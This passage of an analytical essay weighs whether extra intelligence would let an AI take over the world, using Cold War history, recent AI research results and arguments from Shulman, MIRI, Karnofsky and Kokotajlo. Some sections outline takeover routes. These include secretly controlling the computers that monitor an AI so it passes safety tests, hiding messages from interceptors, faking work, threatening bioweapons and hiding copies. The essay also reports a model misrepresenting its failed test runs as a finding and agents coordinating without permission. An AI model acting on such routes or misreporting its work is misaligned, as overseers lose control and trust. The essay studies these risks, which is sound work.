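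Finally, the bots had played more than a million games by December 2025, and their developers could fix a weakness and try again. An AI could not practice a takeover this way, as titotal pointed out in making the general case. The defenders would also lack practice, whereas Xiong needed days of games against Leela before he won.

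## What a thousand genius-years of thought would add

Leela could start without a knight and still beat grandmasters because it plays chess better than any human. Neither superpower could hire a strategist better than any human, but each could have hired more people as good as the best it already had. A genius-year is one year of full-time work, about 2,000 hours, by a person of the very highest ability. How much a thousand more genius-years would have added depends on how many the superpowers had already used and how often a shortage of thought held them back.

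### How much thought the Cold War used

In about 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly 250 million adults between them. Suppose that 1 adult in 10,000 is a genius and that 2% of geniuses spent their working lives on the contest. That gives 25,000 geniuses, with 500 of them working on the contest at any one time. Over 40 years they would have put in

250,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 2% × 40 = 20,000 genius-years

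Apart from the population and the dates, these inputs are guesses, and the total rises or falls in proportion to each of them.

| Change to the first estimate | Genius-years used | What a thousand more would add |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 5% |
| 1 adult in 100,000 is a genius | 2,000 | 50% |
| 10% of geniuses worked on the contest | 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.5% of geniuses worked on the contest | 5,000 | 20% |
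| Only the first 20 years count | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 is a genius, and 0.2% worked on the contest | 200 | 500% |

The share who worked on the contest is the hardest number to choose. It could be 10% if weapons designers count, since both countries' arms industries employed huge numbers of engineers. But an engineer who improved a missile's guidance made one side stronger without looking for a way to win. Far fewer people had the job of finding a winning strategy, and hardly any of them were planning a takeover, so the last row may be the closest estimate for takeover itself.

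Both countries also wasted talent. American officials accused Qian Xuesen, one of the founders of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, of communist sympathies. In 1955 he left for China, where he led the missile programme. Soviet universities turned away many gifted Jewish applicants. Much of the thought on each side also went into countering the other's, so a thousand genius-years given to only one side should be compared with that side's total. On the first estimate, they would have increased it by 10%, rather than the 5% they would have added to the combined total.

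The extra thought would matter more if it all went into one plan. Project Solarium, Eisenhower's comparison of three strategies, took about twenty people about six weeks, or two to three working years in total. A thousand genius-years is roughly 400 times that. The superpowers sometimes concentrated talent on one goal, most famously at Los Alamos, which produced the atomic bomb. But when a group commits early to one plan, its members can all make the same mistake.

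If a first-rate thinker cost $20,000 a year in the 1950s, including an office and assistants, a thousand genius-years would have cost $20 million, about 1% of the price of the Manhattan Project. The United States and the Soviet Union could each have paid that easily, so money was not the obstacle. Either they could not find enough such people, or they did not expect more thinking to help.

### What a thousand working years cost in 2026

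By 2026 a company could buy thinking time without recruiting anyone. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

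About 10,000 agents worked at the same time, and the proof came 88 hours after the first one started. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved many of the agents from other problems partway through. A related problem about the Euler equations, which ignore viscosity, took only about 100 agents 50 hours, or 2.5 working years.

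The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while working on Navier–Stokes, and 300 billion across all the problems OpenAI gave them. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million, and a thousand working years at the same pace about $15 million. OpenAI used a stronger internal model, whose running cost is unknown.

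Future supply is much larger. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips that factories are likely to produce by the end of 2027. If the agents ran the best models nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. At the lower figure, they would do a thousand working years in about four minutes and the whole Cold War's 20,000 in about 75 minutes. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology.

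However, hours are an awkward way to compare agents with people. Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year. The agents wrote 65,000 times as much on Navier–Stokes alone, so converting by words instead of hours would give 65,000 working years rather than 440. The larger figure is hard to take seriously, since people do much of their thinking without words and many of the agents' words went on false starts. But the gap between the two figures shows that working years are a poor measure of the work's value.

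### Whether an agent-hour is worth a genius-hour

The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing charts. It graded the models by the standards it sets for employees, who are skilled but not necessarily geniuses. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported for Epoch that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but that none of the six models tested fully met the standard on any task.

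The mistakes would be serious in a strategist. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In the later tests, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and struggled to identify what mattered. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also concludes from early evidence that it cannot yet do so.

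An hour of work may be worth nothing if somebody has to redo it, however little it cost. But in mathematics an agent-hour may be worth more than a genius-hour, since generations of gifted mathematicians had failed to settle Navier–Stokes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes the same unevenness within single jobs. He says the newest model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

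So there is no single exchange rate between agent-hours and genius-hours. If an agent-hour is worth a hundredth of a genius-hour, the Navier–Stokes effort comes to 4.4 genius-years, and if it is worth ten genius-hours, 4,400. A takeover plan would need some work that agents do very well, such as breaking into computers. It would also require judging which officials can be trusted and noticing when the plan is failing, and for that work an agent-hour in late 2026 was probably worth well under one genius-hour.

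People also contributed to the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Two outside mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had already solved a version of the Euler problem, and Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster had spent months on work he thought could define his career. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a partly wrong rumour that somebody had solved two of the great problems. Knowing that a problem can be solved is a large part of deciding to work on it, and Stalin likewise ordered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb only after Hiroshima.

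### Problems that thought can finish

A mathematician can complete a proof without a laboratory, and a computer can verify every step if the proof is written in a language such as Lean. Another model took 17 hours to put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. Extra thought is most valuable on problems like this, because the people or machines doing the thinking can check their own success.

OpenAI's effort also shows what sharing ideas can add. Groups of agents first tried different versions of the problem and different approaches. After one group solved the Euler problem, OpenAI gave the solution to the other groups and moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Later it used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A thousand human geniuses would have needed months of meetings to share as much. Cold War agencies often prevented such sharing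 on purpose, as in MKUltra, where only two people knew the whole programme.

Breaking a cipher is similar, as long as the attacker knows the design. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved its key strength, in 60 hours and for about $100,000. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The model also found a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

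Models have also broken schemes other than HAWK. On a set of 191 codebreaking tasks, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve of the full-strength ones (The Hacker News, 2026). But human effort was still necessary. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that one of Anthropic's results was correct. Another difficulty was that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", as a researcher quoted in Willison (2026) complained.

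A thousand genius-years of thought would have helped Cold War codebreakers a great deal, but they would still have needed radio stations to intercept messages and a government able to act on what they read.

### Problems that need tests

Protein design is only partly a problem of the same kind. A designer can work on a computer, but nobody can be sure that a new protein works until somebody makes it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models designed small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the chemical sequences and chose which designs to test.

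The results come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. It compares them with RFdiffusion, a specialised design program whose creators reported a 19% success rate in a separate experiment. The last column shows how many designs a laboratory would have to test for a 95% chance that at least one works, if each has the same independent chance of working. For a success rate p, that is the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.95.

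| Task | Designs tested | Designs that attached | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) | 26 |
| RFdiffusion's original rate, for comparison | – | 19% | 15 |
| Redesigned binding parts of six very small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) | 3 |
| Redesigned pieces of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) | 3 |

The models produced at least one working design for every target, but could not predict which 35 of the 322 designs would work. Redesigning an existing antibody was much easier, because most of the testing had already happened in nature or in an earlier chemist's lab. Better thinking can therefore reduce the number of tests from 26 to 15 or even 3, but not to zero. A protein that attaches to its target also needs much more work before it becomes a medicine.

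If AI speeds up having ideas more than it speeds up testing them, untested designs will pile up. Instant thinking would shorten a ten-year project to seven years if thinking took 30% of the time and building and testing took the rest, or to two years if thinking took 80%. Most Cold War weapons projects were closer to the first case. A thinker could save more time by finding a design that needs fewer tests, but engineers would still have to run the remaining tests to learn whether the design was right.

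### Why each extra year tends to add less

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, provides some of the best evidence on diminishing returns. It defines research productivity as the rate of progress in a field divided by the number of researchers working in it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole American economy, the economists found that research productivity had halved about every thirteen years. A likely reason is that people find the easier ideas first.

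This measure is demanding, because it treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. The engineers who doubled the number of transistors on a chip in 2014 added millions of times more transistors than the engineers of 1971 did. Takeover also differs from chipmaking in that it might need only one breakthrough, and steady growth across an industry is little help in predicting when a single discovery will come.

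AI research shows a similar pattern over a much shorter time. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, notes that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship held at every scale, each doubling of tokens would add only about 7% more experiments. Some of the gap must come from other limits, such as the computers that experiments need. Naam, who admits that the data are thin, argues more broadly that adding agents mainly solves problems faster and helps much less with harder ones. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wonders how much this matters while the models keep improving.

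A simple model gives a feel for how diminishing returns affect a search. Suppose nobody knows how much thought a workable takeover plan requires, and every tenfold increase in the total has a 10% chance of finding one. If the superpowers had already used N genius-years without success, the chance that another thousand would find a plan is

10% × log₁₀((N + 1,000) / N)

This is about 0.2% if 20,000 genius-years have already been used, 1.8% if 2,000 have, and 7.8% if 200 have. The 10% is invented, but the comparison does not depend on it. The extra thought adds almost forty times as much if hardly anyone had worked on the problem before. That supports the view that intelligence would be enough, because the superpowers mostly worked on other things.

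Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the economic idea of a marginal return in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A marginal return is what one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force with plenty of aircraft and few pilots gains little from another aircraft. Amodei lists five things that limit the gains from more intelligence when it is already plentiful: the speed of the physical world, the need for data, problems too complex to predict, laws and habits that restrict what people do, and the laws of physics.

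Amodei still expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, partly because it could invent better experiments and ways round some of the obstacles. A tenfold gain would have been enormous in the Cold War if only one side had it. But his forecast is for minds that are better than Nobel Prize winners and work much faster, so it does not show what more human thinkers would have achieved. His list of limits is more useful here. Each one held up at least one Cold War project, and more thinkers would have eased some but not all of them.

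### Long plans and unwilling people

Barak and Edelman doubt that extra intelligence helps much with long-range strategy, and think it helps most over the medium term. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones at forecasting days or weeks ahead, but they cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next year. On this view, a thousand genius-years of thought in 1950 might have improved plans for the Korean War, but could not have predicted who would lead the Soviet Union in 1985.

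Barak and Edelman compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser proposes single decisions and gives reasons that people can check, for example that selling a product at a loss will win customers. The chief executive follows a strategy too complicated to explain, which works only if everybody trusts it for years. They doubt that a sensible board would agree to this. RAND's strategists had the same difficulty, because a general could act on a study of where to park bombers but had no way to check a forty-year plan for winning the Cold War.

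One reader replied that an AI would need only one elaborate strategy that works, so general reasons why such strategies tend to fail cannot rule it out. Another reply is that a small advantage in judgement can matter a great deal over a long plan. If a plan has 40 steps and each has a 90% chance of going right, it succeeds about 1.5% of the time. If better thinking raises the chance to 95% per step, it succeeds about 13% of the time, almost nine times as often. A planner can also correct mistakes along the way.

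In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama responds to an engineer at an AI company who suggested that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama answers that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay for it, workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers do not want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs resell water at high prices and will fight to keep the business. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

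He goes too far, because people do sometimes overcome it. Ek Sonn Chan took over the water authority in Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, in 1993, when it was losing about 70% of its water to leaks and theft. He dismissed corrupt staff, installed meters and made powerful customers pay, and by 2008 the losses were about 6%. This took unusual skill, but it also took fifteen years, an official post, government support and foreign donors' money. A brilliant adviser without the post could have written the same plan but might not have been able to get anyone to carry it out.

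Fukuyama makes a similar point about designing objects. He thinks no amount of intelligence can replace the process of trying something, watching it fail and changing it. The protein experiments support a weaker version of his claim, since good designs needed far fewer trials than poor ones but still needed some.

### Three Cold War cases with more thought

The psychic spying programme needed very little extra thought, though it lasted more than twenty years. Suppose remote viewers could pick the right photograph out of five a third of the time. An experiment with about 165 viewings would have a 95% chance of detecting this ability and a 1% chance of mistaking luck for it. One competent statistician could have designed the experiment in a few weeks, and a laboratory could have finished it within a year. The remaining 999 genius-years would have added almost nothing if there was nothing to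 find. They might even have done harm, because clever people are good at inventing reasons to dismiss a failed experiment.

A few weeks of careful checking could likewise have stopped the Bay of Pigs invasion, but President Kennedy already had good advice. Senator William Fulbright gave him a memorandum against the plan more than two weeks before the landing, and Kennedy went ahead. More geniuses would have given him more advice, but he would still have had to decide which of it to believe.

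Using the rest of the thousand years to find a plan that worked would have been much harder. The planners would have wanted to know which Cuban officers were unhappy, whom they trusted and what they feared, and nobody in Washington could work that out by thinking. They needed informants in Cuba, where the police were arresting suspects by the thousand. Covert campaigns against Soviet allies succeeded only about one time in ten. Excellent planning might have doubled or tripled that rate, but the plan would probably still have failed.

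More thought, especially early on, would have helped most with the atomic bomb. When Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934, the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that the atoms might have broken into large pieces. She was right, but she did not test the idea, and hardly anyone took it seriously. The equipment needed was modest, so a few more first-rate physicists and chemists working on the question could well have discovered fission three or four years before Hahn and Strassmann did. But Germany might have benefited as much as anyone, and in the mid-1930s no government was ready to spend a fortune on a new weapon.

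After 1942 the bomb depended mainly on factories, so better theory would have saved little money. It could have saved some time. Soviet spies delivered ideas that others had already worked out, which saved the Soviet programme perhaps six months to two years.

Ideas could, however, have made the factories smaller. The Manhattan Project tried separating uranium with centrifuges, which spin a gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, but dropped them for methods that used enormous amounts of electricity. After the war, a group of captured German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union, including the engineer Gernot Zippe, developed a much better centrifuge. Later machines of this type use about a fiftieth of the electricity of the main American method. Zippe's group spent years testing bearings and rotors, so thought alone would not have produced the machine in 1943, but a larger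 and better team might have built it much sooner.

A cheaper method would not necessarily have given the United States more control. Few countries could follow it partly because the vast plants were so difficult to build. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its own bombs. If American scientists had found a cheaper method in 1943, Soviet spies would probably have learned of it soon afterwards, and the nuclear monopoly might have ended before 1949.

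## Whether a far more capable actor would escape these limits

Someone who expects a superintelligence to take over the world can accept nearly everything in the Cold War record and still reject the comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union each faced an equal that could destroy its cities, disagreed internally about what to do, and relied on human minds to plan. A superintelligence might have none of these handicaps. If so, the failure of either country to take over the world in four decades would be poor evidence about whether a superintelligence could, just as draws between grandmasters are poor evidence about how a chess engine would do against them.

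### Equals, retaliation and division

Each superpower could counter much of what the other achieved. Soviet physicists matched the American atomic bomb within about four years, and a Soviet agent betrayed the Western-backed landings in Albania. A superintelligence's opponents would be worse at inventing and planning, so they might be unable to counter its discoveries.

But the superpowers also failed against much weaker opponents. The United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan after nine years, though both opponents had help from the other superpower. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, answered a similar objection in a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said that American forces could destroy any fixed position in Vietnam or Afghanistan, but that legal, ethical and reputational limits kept them from crushing the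 local fighters. An AI without such limits could also watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones. This is a good account of how an AI might hold a country, but it assumes the AI already controls the country and its phone networks.

Fear of retaliation might also restrain an AI less than it restrained Kennedy or Khrushchev. Shulman points out that developers constantly create and delete copies of AI models, so a model developed this way may care little whether any one copy survives. It could accept a nuclear war if some copies and enough equipment to rebuild industry remained. Shulman admits that this equipment would have to be enormous with present technology, or else depend on technology the AI had yet to develop.

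Until an AI had such equipment, it would have more to fear from a catastrophe than the superpowers did. Governments could hope that some of their people would survive a nuclear war and carry on, but an AI would need people to run power stations and chip factories. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). If an AI killed everyone with a pandemic before it could run industry by itself, the electricity would fail and the AI would shut down too.

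Internal division greatly hampered the superpowers. Kennedy moved the Bay of Pigs landing to a worse place to hide the American role, and Truman did not trust his own generals with the bomb. A million copies of one AI might pursue a single goal without such disputes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that large numbers of OpenAI's agents had coordinated without permission. That is some evidence that AI systems can act together against their developers' wishes, though they would have to keep cooperating for much longer to take over the world.

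Alexander doubts that AI systems with different goals would unite. He imagines a cake-making robot that secretly wants sugar crystals and a steak-making robot that secretly wants protein crystals. They have no more reason to join forces than communists and fascists do, and each might get a better deal from people. Millions of systems would also have to discuss a revolt at length, and people could intercept their messages. Shulman thinks interception would be difficult, because the systems could hide messages in ordinary web pages or scientific papers. Copies of one model therefore look more likely to unite than models from rival companies.

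### Better, faster or more numerous minds

The broadest argument for the power of a better mind compares humans with other species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people do to their forests. Carlsmith treats this dominance as a reason to worry about building agents more capable than humans. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, adds two comparisons. Builders pay no attention to the crabgrass on a construction site, and people stopped keeping most horses once they had cars.

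The Cold War doesn't show what a large gap in intelligence would do, because the superpowers were equally intelligent. The gap between people and chimpanzees is huge, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, because people also had hands, large numbers and tools that took many generations to accumulate. A new AI would get the knowledge behind those tools by reading, but it would still need a physical means of using it.

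Speed might make up for some of this. MIRI suggests we should expect a superintelligence to be at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each would do about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI expects such a superintelligence to defeat humanity through better technology, as a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

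MIRI accepts that technology needs testing, and that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster would not develop it 10,000 times faster. If a weapon needs 50 tests, one after another, and each takes a week, the tests will take almost a year however quickly the scientists think. MIRI argues that fast thinkers would work like the designers of space probes, who simulate everything they can because each real test is expensive. It also expects them to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which they could test much more quickly than aircraft. This would shorten the delay, though the protein experiments in the previous section still needed real tests after the modelling was done.

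Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines an extreme difference in speed. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a code that transmits one picture every ten years. People work out that they live inside a computer simulation and that its makers are rather stupid aliens in a universe with different physics. They learn the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and send designs to laboratories that make molecules to order. They then trick one alien into mixing the contents of some vials, which assemble themselves into tiny machines. The aliens never suspect anything. The whole plan takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the aliens.

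The story is meant to show that even Einstein made very poor use of evidence. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. titotal, the computational physicist whose chess games appeared earlier, disagrees. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder, so no amount of thought can recover the attraction from a video. To measure the gravity between lead balls in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build special apparatus and shield it from the air. titotal also shows a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both were made with computer graphics software that contains no theory of gravity.

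Titotal is right about the apple, but that objection matters less for the rest of the story, because a real AI would start with much of what humanity has written, including the results of Cavendish's experiment. The last few steps are a greater problem. The humans in the story think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, so an experiment that takes one hour in the aliens' world would last almost seven million years for the humans. Their plan fits into three days because the machines work the first time the alien mixes the vials, and Yudkowsky does not explain how thought alone could guarantee that.

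On Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks people should worry about such a population even if none of its members were geniuses. The AI population could start with several hundred million workers, earn money, rent more computers and grow into billions. It could also fake its work, so that a company believed its AI systems were making profits while they used its servers for their own plans.

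The Cold War evidence bears most directly on this argument, because it concerns large numbers of human-level minds. Karnofsky's starting AI workforce equals 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and in 1960 each superpower had about 6–7% of the world's people. Each also had armies and factories, and neither took over the world. Unlike the superpowers, Karnofsky's AI population could grow much faster and would work inside its opponents' companies. He also assumes that the AI systems would coordinate against humanity. Critics say that many companies and governments will have AI and will balance each other. He replies that only the total strength of AI systems against people matters, which is true if the systems unite, but Alexander doubts that they would.

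### How an AI might gain machines and allies

Shulman describes how an AI without physical power could obtain it. He begins with computer security, because the programs that train, monitor and restrict an AI run on computers. An AI that secretly took over those computers could make itself pass every safety test. It might then do nothing hostile for years while people, pleased with its work, built robots and automated weapons for it to run. The AI would take over when the army stopped obeying human orders.

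An AI that feared discovery might have to act sooner. Shulman thinks it could steal money, but that even tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a nation-sized army. It could threaten to release an engineered disease, since biological weapons need much less equipment than nuclear ones. It could also offer its help to a country behind in AI, such as North Korea or Russia, in exchange for land, workers and server farms. If one government refused, another might accept. Patel found it hard to believe that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army.

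During the Cold War, countries often accepted a superpower's help without giving up their independence. Egypt, for example, took Soviet weapons for years, then expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in 1972 and later moved closer to the United States. But Egypt could still use its tanks after the advisers had left. A country whose weapons and power grid ran on an AI's software might find the AI much harder to expel.

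Most of these arguments give the AI something besides intelligence, as the table shows.

| Argument | What the stronger side has besides intelligence |
|---|---|
| People and other species | Hands, numbers and thousands of years of accumulated tools |
| MIRI's nation of scientists | Extreme speed, and the computers to run it |
| *That Alien Message* | Even greater speed, internet access and laboratories that accept orders |
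| Karnofsky's many copies | Hundreds of millions of workers on other people's computers |
| Shulman's patient AI | Robots and weapons that people built and put under its control |
| Shulman's hurried AI | Stolen money, a weapon of mass destruction, an allied state's land and factories |

*That Alien Message* comes closest to a takeover by intelligence alone, because its humans begin with only a way to communicate, but it is fiction, and its author could make every step work. Shulman's patient AI seems the most plausible because it avoids nearly all the obstacles that stopped the superpowers. It does not have to build factories in secret, recruit officers or defeat an army. But it gains power because people choose to rely on it, so its success would show the danger of delegating control more than the power of intelligence alone.

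### Small forces that conquered empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, argues that a takeover doesn't need overwhelming strength, and cites three conquests by very small forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops, seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513 against opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

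Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of the Europeans' success. He argues that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his equipment and then gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He also credits the Europeans with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Pizarro seems to have copied Cortés in taking the emperor hostage, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts along the African coast. An AI would have no such experience, and Kokotajlo can only suggest that greater intelligence might make up for the lack of it.

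Historians object that most of the conquerors of Mexico were Mexican. In Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), Matthew Restall writes that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers during the siege. Kokotajlo similarly counts about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* puts the Spanish force at a few thousand, still a small minority.

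The allies also made their own decisions. After the defenders captured and killed 68 Spaniards in late June 1521, tens of thousands of these allies went home, and they returned in July once the defenders were losing. Restall adds that the Spaniards were far from controlling Mexico when the city surrendered, and that campaigns in and around the old empire lasted another 26 years. He thinks the conquest looks astonishing mainly because the conquistadors wrote self-promoting accounts of it.

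These objections make Cortés's conquest less impressive, but they also make it a better model for an AI takeover. He joined a war that many local people already wanted to fight, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties and subjugated their allies. Shulman and Kokotajlo both imagine an AI doing the same, with human factions doing most of the fighting. The CIA succeeded in a similar way in Iran, where powerful people already wanted Mossadegh gone, and failed in Albania, where the police left it nobody to work with.

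The role of disease is harder to judge. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, apparently with Spanish troops sent to arrest Cortés, and weakened the defenders during the siege. Kokotajlo replies that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that Afonso won without an epidemic. He says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that reading more history did not change his overall opinion. Afonso's victories support his reply, but Afonso captured only ports. Both empires brought down by a few hundred men were suffering epidemics at the time.

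Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors did not fail often, which is doubtful. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528. Only four reached Mexico, eight years later. Florida had no emperor to capture and no empire full of resentful subjects. Afonso also failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea trade route open to his rivals.

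The economist James Miller's list of precedents, the source of the earlier account of Pizarro, has the same weakness on a larger scale. It includes the Normans, the Bolsheviks, Napoleon and the East India Company, a British trading firm that came to rule much of India. The examples show, as Miller intended, that particular dangers have happened before. But because the list includes only winners, it can't show how often small groups win, and almost everyone on it had soldiers. Some of the victories were also later reversed. A coalition eventually defeated Napoleon, and the British government took India away from the East India Company in 1858.

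One of Miller's modern examples, which involves no army, is the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out, because too many people depended on him. An AI that ran much of a country's economy might be equally hard to switch off. But it would first have to become that useful, and Altman had spent years building his position in full view.

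### How persuasive AI already is

Nearly every takeover plan for an AI without an army begins with persuading someone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's ability to persuade with that of people who had strong incentives to win. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved it.

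| Human persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching involved practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues examined 275 people individually and found none who was clearly better than the AI. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity.

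The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So these models could produce relevant facts much faster than a good debater, but had no deeper insight into people. An AI could use that speed in millions of text conversations at once, though it might help less in a single conversation with a general who wanted time to think.

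Other experiments had similar results. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on more than 19,000 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested open argument about a stated policy, whereas an AI planning a takeover would need to hide its aims. But it could still argue openly for a policy without revealing its motive. For example, it could honestly tell a minister that automated factories would make the country richer, and say nothing about who would control them.

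Agreeing with a policy is also much easier than committing treason. The shah of Iran signed the decrees against Mossadegh only after weeks of pressure, although he stood to gain from them. AI's lead in the Hackenburg experiments was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, so officials may be somewhat harder to persuade in their own fields. Shulman himself expects a lot of resistance, and treats persuasion as one tool among several rather than a guaranteed way to win.

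### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A state with a much better AI than its rivals might hope to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used, which neither superpower managed to do. Shulman suggests AI could interpret sensor data well enough to find hidden submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. He also points to the two American wars against Iraq, in which he thinks better-aimed weapons helped produce losses of about 100 to 1.

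Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state seemed close to building an AI that could dominate other states, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by espionage and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think the threat of sabotage could deter states from racing for control of the world.

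The threat may be hard to make credible. Governments can count missile silos, but they may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, or whether it has copied its best model to a hidden site. The United States did not bomb Soviet atomic factories even when it alone had nuclear weapons, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be much more dangerous. The threat would also do little against an AI that had escaped its owner's control and hidden copies of itself, because this kind of deterrence applies to governments with known buildings.

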